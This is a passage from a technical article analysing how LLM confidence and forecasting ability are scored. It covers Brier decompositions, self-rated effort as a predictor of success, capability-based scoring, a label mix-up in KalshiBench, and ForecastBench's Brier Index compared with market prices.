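| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.344 | 0.367 | 0.247 | −0.48 |

Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro tie on the Brier score because Gemini gets more answers right, while Claude's confidence better separates its right answers from its wrong ones. The paper calls Claude the best-calibrated model because of its Brier score, but GPT-5 Standard has a slightly lower expected calibration error (ECE). The human tester, who had internet access and one minute per question, has the lowest ECE and the highest skill score in the table.

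The guessing baseline of 0.1875 is also easy to misread. Claude Opus 4.1 scored worse than this, although it was right two thirds of the time and its skill score is positive. A model that is right 67.3% of the time and always states 67.3% confidence would score 0.220. It would look worse than random guessing because it is harder to predict whether an answer is right at 67% accuracy than at 25%.

### Murphy's terms for self-ratings

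In *Beyond Confidence*, Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues (2026) had 12 LLMs answer questions from 38 tasks, with about 400 questions in each of eight domains at each of two difficulty levels. After each answer, the model rated its confidence, effort, understanding and ability from 1 to 10, along with three emotional dimensions such as pleasantness. The researchers then rescaled the ratings to serve as probabilities of success (with effort reversed) and calculated Murphy's calibration and resolution terms for each dimension.

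Averaged over the models, effort had the lowest calibration term and the highest resolution term at both difficulty levels. Confidence had reasonable resolution but a much higher calibration term. Pleasantness also had a low calibration term, but only because its values stayed close to the mean.

The resolution result is more informative than the calibration result. An effort rating of 7 out of 10 isn't a probability, so the calibration term depends on how the researchers converted ratings to probabilities, while the resolution term depends only on how the ratings group the answers. Sample size has little effect here, because ten possible ratings on about 3,200 answers can inflate a term by at most 0.0008.

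But pooling the tasks could inflate the resolution term, as pooling weather forecasts for islands with different climates does. If a model reports more effort on hard tasks, its ratings can separate easy tasks from hard ones without separating right from wrong answers within a task. Bhattacharyya and colleagues found that the effort and ability ratings largely kept their predictive value after controlling for task difficulty, so differences in difficulty probably don't fully explain that value.

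Using each model's best dimension instead of confidence raised the AUC by 6.7 to 10.1 percentage points, depending on the group of models and the difficulty. These gains are somewhat optimistic if the same answers were used both to pick the best dimension and to measure its AUC. A more practical test let the models decline hard questions. Claude 4.5 Sonnet got 28.2% right when it had to answer all of them. When it could decline, it correctly answered 35.2% of the questions it attempted after reflecting on its confidence, and 39.4% after reflecting on the effort required.

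### Scoring against the model's chance of success

An LLM can answer a question correctly on one try and incorrectly on the next. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* therefore scores confidence against μ, the model's chance of answering the question correctly, instead of against whether one answer is correct. On average, the ordinary Brier score is higher than this "capability" score by the average of μ(1 − μ). If μ is 0.6 and the model states 60% confidence, its expected ordinary score is 0.24 and its capability score is 0.

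The evaluator can only estimate μ from sampled answers, so this score needs the small-sample correction described earlier. With ten samples and a μ of 0.6, the correction subtracts 0.024 on average.

The paper shows how large the random part can be. Its test on 500 math problems used a confidence of 1 when one sampled answer was right and 0 when it was wrong. Scored against that answer, this confidence gets a perfect ordinary score of 0, but its mean squared distance from the model's success rate μ was 0.054 for Qwen3-8B, 0.035 for Olmo-3-7B and 0.024 for gpt-oss-20b. These distances estimate the average of μ(1 − μ), so the ordinary scores of two of these models could differ by 0.03 just because one answers less consistently.

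The difference between the model's confidence in a single answer and μ, its chance of success on one attempt, matters most when a user plans to try several times. The chance that at least one of 64 attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − μ)⁶⁴. For Qwen3-8B, predicting this chance from the single-answer confidence gave a mean squared error of 0.154. A small program trained to predict μ from the model's internal activations had an error of 0.013.

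Even with the correction, different models' scores aren't comparable. If a model always reports its average accuracy as its confidence, its capability score equals the variance of μ across questions, which differs from model to model.

### KalshiBench and the wrong label

Forecasts of real events avoid most of these problems. A model can't control the result of an election, and every model faces the same outcomes, so the uncertainty term is the same for all of them. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nel, 2025) introduced KalshiBench, a set of questions from Kalshi, a US exchange where people bet on future events. Five LLMs answered 300 questions that were settled after October 1, 2025, the latest training cutoff among them. The answer was "yes" for 40% of the questions, so always forecasting the base rate gives a Brier score of 0.241.

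Only Claude Opus 4.5 beat the baseline, with a Brier score of 0.227 and a skill score of 0.06. Nel concludes that all five models are overconfident. Nel also concludes that extended reasoning makes calibration worse, because GPT-5.2, which used the most reasoning, had the worst score.

The published tables suggest another explanation. The prompt asked for an answer and for the probability that the answer is "yes". A model that answers "no" should usually put this probability below 50%:

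| Model | Times it answered "no" | Times it put "yes" below 50% | Brier score | Skill score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 191 | 177 | 0.227 | 0.06 |
| Qwen3-235B | 228 | 117 | 0.346 | −0.44 |
| Kimi-K2 | 211 | 70 | 0.347 | −0.45 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 204 | 42 | 0.339 | −0.41 |
| GPT-5.2 | 231 | 1 | 0.433 | −0.80 |

GPT-5.2 answered "no" 231 times but stated a probability below 50% only once, so it was almost certainly stating its confidence in its own answer, which the benchmark scored as the probability of "yes". When it stated more than 90%, the event happened only about a third of the time, but its answers were right about 72% of the time. If its numbers are confidence in its own answers, the published averages imply a Brier score of about 0.25. GPT-5.2 would still be overconfident and slightly worse than the base rate, but its score would be far below 0.433. The three models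 in the middle of the table seem to have sometimes stated confidence in their answers and sometimes the probability of "yes". The one model that beat the base rate is also the only one that consistently followed the instruction, so the benchmark is weak evidence about whether reasoning harms calibration.

A Brier score shouldn't be read as a measure of calibration, as Claude's own score shows. The published bins give a calibration term of 0.020, a resolution term of 0.034 and an uncertainty term of 0.241. Ferro and Fricker's correction for small samples lowers the calibration term to about 0.012 and the resolution term to about 0.027, so even perfect recalibration would bring the score only to about 0.21. Claude's ECE of 0.12 is partly noise too, since a perfectly calibrated model that gave the same probabilities would have an average ECE of about 0.06 on 300 questions.

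### ForecastBench

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which compares AI systems with superforecasters (people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments). The benchmark combines questions from prediction markets with "dataset" questions generated from sources such as economic statistics, and weights the two types equally.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* (2025) reported that superforecasters were ahead of every model. By July 2026, the best systems had probably matched them, according to the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The top system, from the company Cassi AI, was statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters overall (p = 0.41) and ranked above them on market questions. The institute describes these results as accuracy, not calibration,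 which is the right way to read a total score.

The published number is no longer the Brier score itself. Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, introduced the Brier Index:

Brier Index = (1 − √Brier score) × 100%

The index is 50% for always answering 0.5 and 100% for perfect forecasts, and it gives the same ranking as the Brier score. It was called strictly proper, but the Forecasting Research Institute later acknowledged that this was a mistake. For a single question, the index is 100% minus the absolute error, which rewards exaggeration.

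Different systems answer different questions, so the institute adjusts the scores for difficulty. For a market question, it subtracts the Brier score of the market price on the day the forecast was due. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis, used this adjustment to measure how much forecasters improve on the market price. On 57 settled questions, the superforecasters scored 0.083 and the market 0.100, a lead of 0.017 with a 95% interval from 0.002 to 0.035. Cassi's lead over the market on its own questions was 0.022, with an interval from 0.006 to 0.040. The intervals overlap so much that neither the superforecasters nor Cassi is clearly better.

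Forecasters also see a market price from ten days before the due date. Submitting it unchanged would have given a Brier Index of about 70.9%, compared with 75.6% for superforecasters and 76.6% for Cassi. Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than the market, and none did significantly better after correcting for the number of tests. The market price is much harder to beat than the base rate, and it is probably a more useful reference because anyone can look it up.

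Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* objects that the human forecasts date from 2024 and that AI systems now answer entirely different questions. Good Judgment has a commercial interest because it sells superforecasters' services, but the institute that runs ForecastBench also lists the age of the human forecasts as a caveat and planned a new human round for fall 2026.

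### Comparing scores across benchmarks

Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.103 on ConfidenceBench, and the best AI systems on ForecastBench also scored 0.103 when the Brier Index was introduced, but the two scores measure different things. ConfidenceBench measures how well a model's confidence matches whether its multiple-choice answers are right, and a quarter of its questions are unknowable. ForecastBench measures the accuracy of forecasts of events, adjusted for difficulty.

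KalshiBench scores also can't be compared with ForecastBench scores. About half of ForecastBench's market questions have a price within 0.05 of 0 or 1. If such a price is right, a perfect forecaster's expected score on that question is at most 0.0475. As in the example by Paleka and colleagues, the mix of near-certain and even-odds questions can affect the score more than the forecaster's skill does. Nel's comparison of Claude's 0.227 with the 0.15 to 0.20 that superforecasters typically get can't support his conclusion that Claude is approaching expert level, because the superforecasters' scores come from other questions.

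The superforecasters' ForecastBench index on market questions fell from 80.3% in April 2026 to 75.6% in August, although their forecasts and their lead over the market hadn't changed. Dominus traced the fall to the market's average Brier score over all questions, which the institute adds back as a constant after the adjustment. That average rose as harder questions entered the pool.

A contest on the same questions needs no such adjustment. The forecasting platform Metaculus regularly pits ten professional forecasters against a team of the ten best bots. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the professionals led by 0.26 points per question (p = 0.935), compared with about 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. These are head-to-head points, not Brier scores, so they measure the gap between the teams but not either team's accuracy or calibration.
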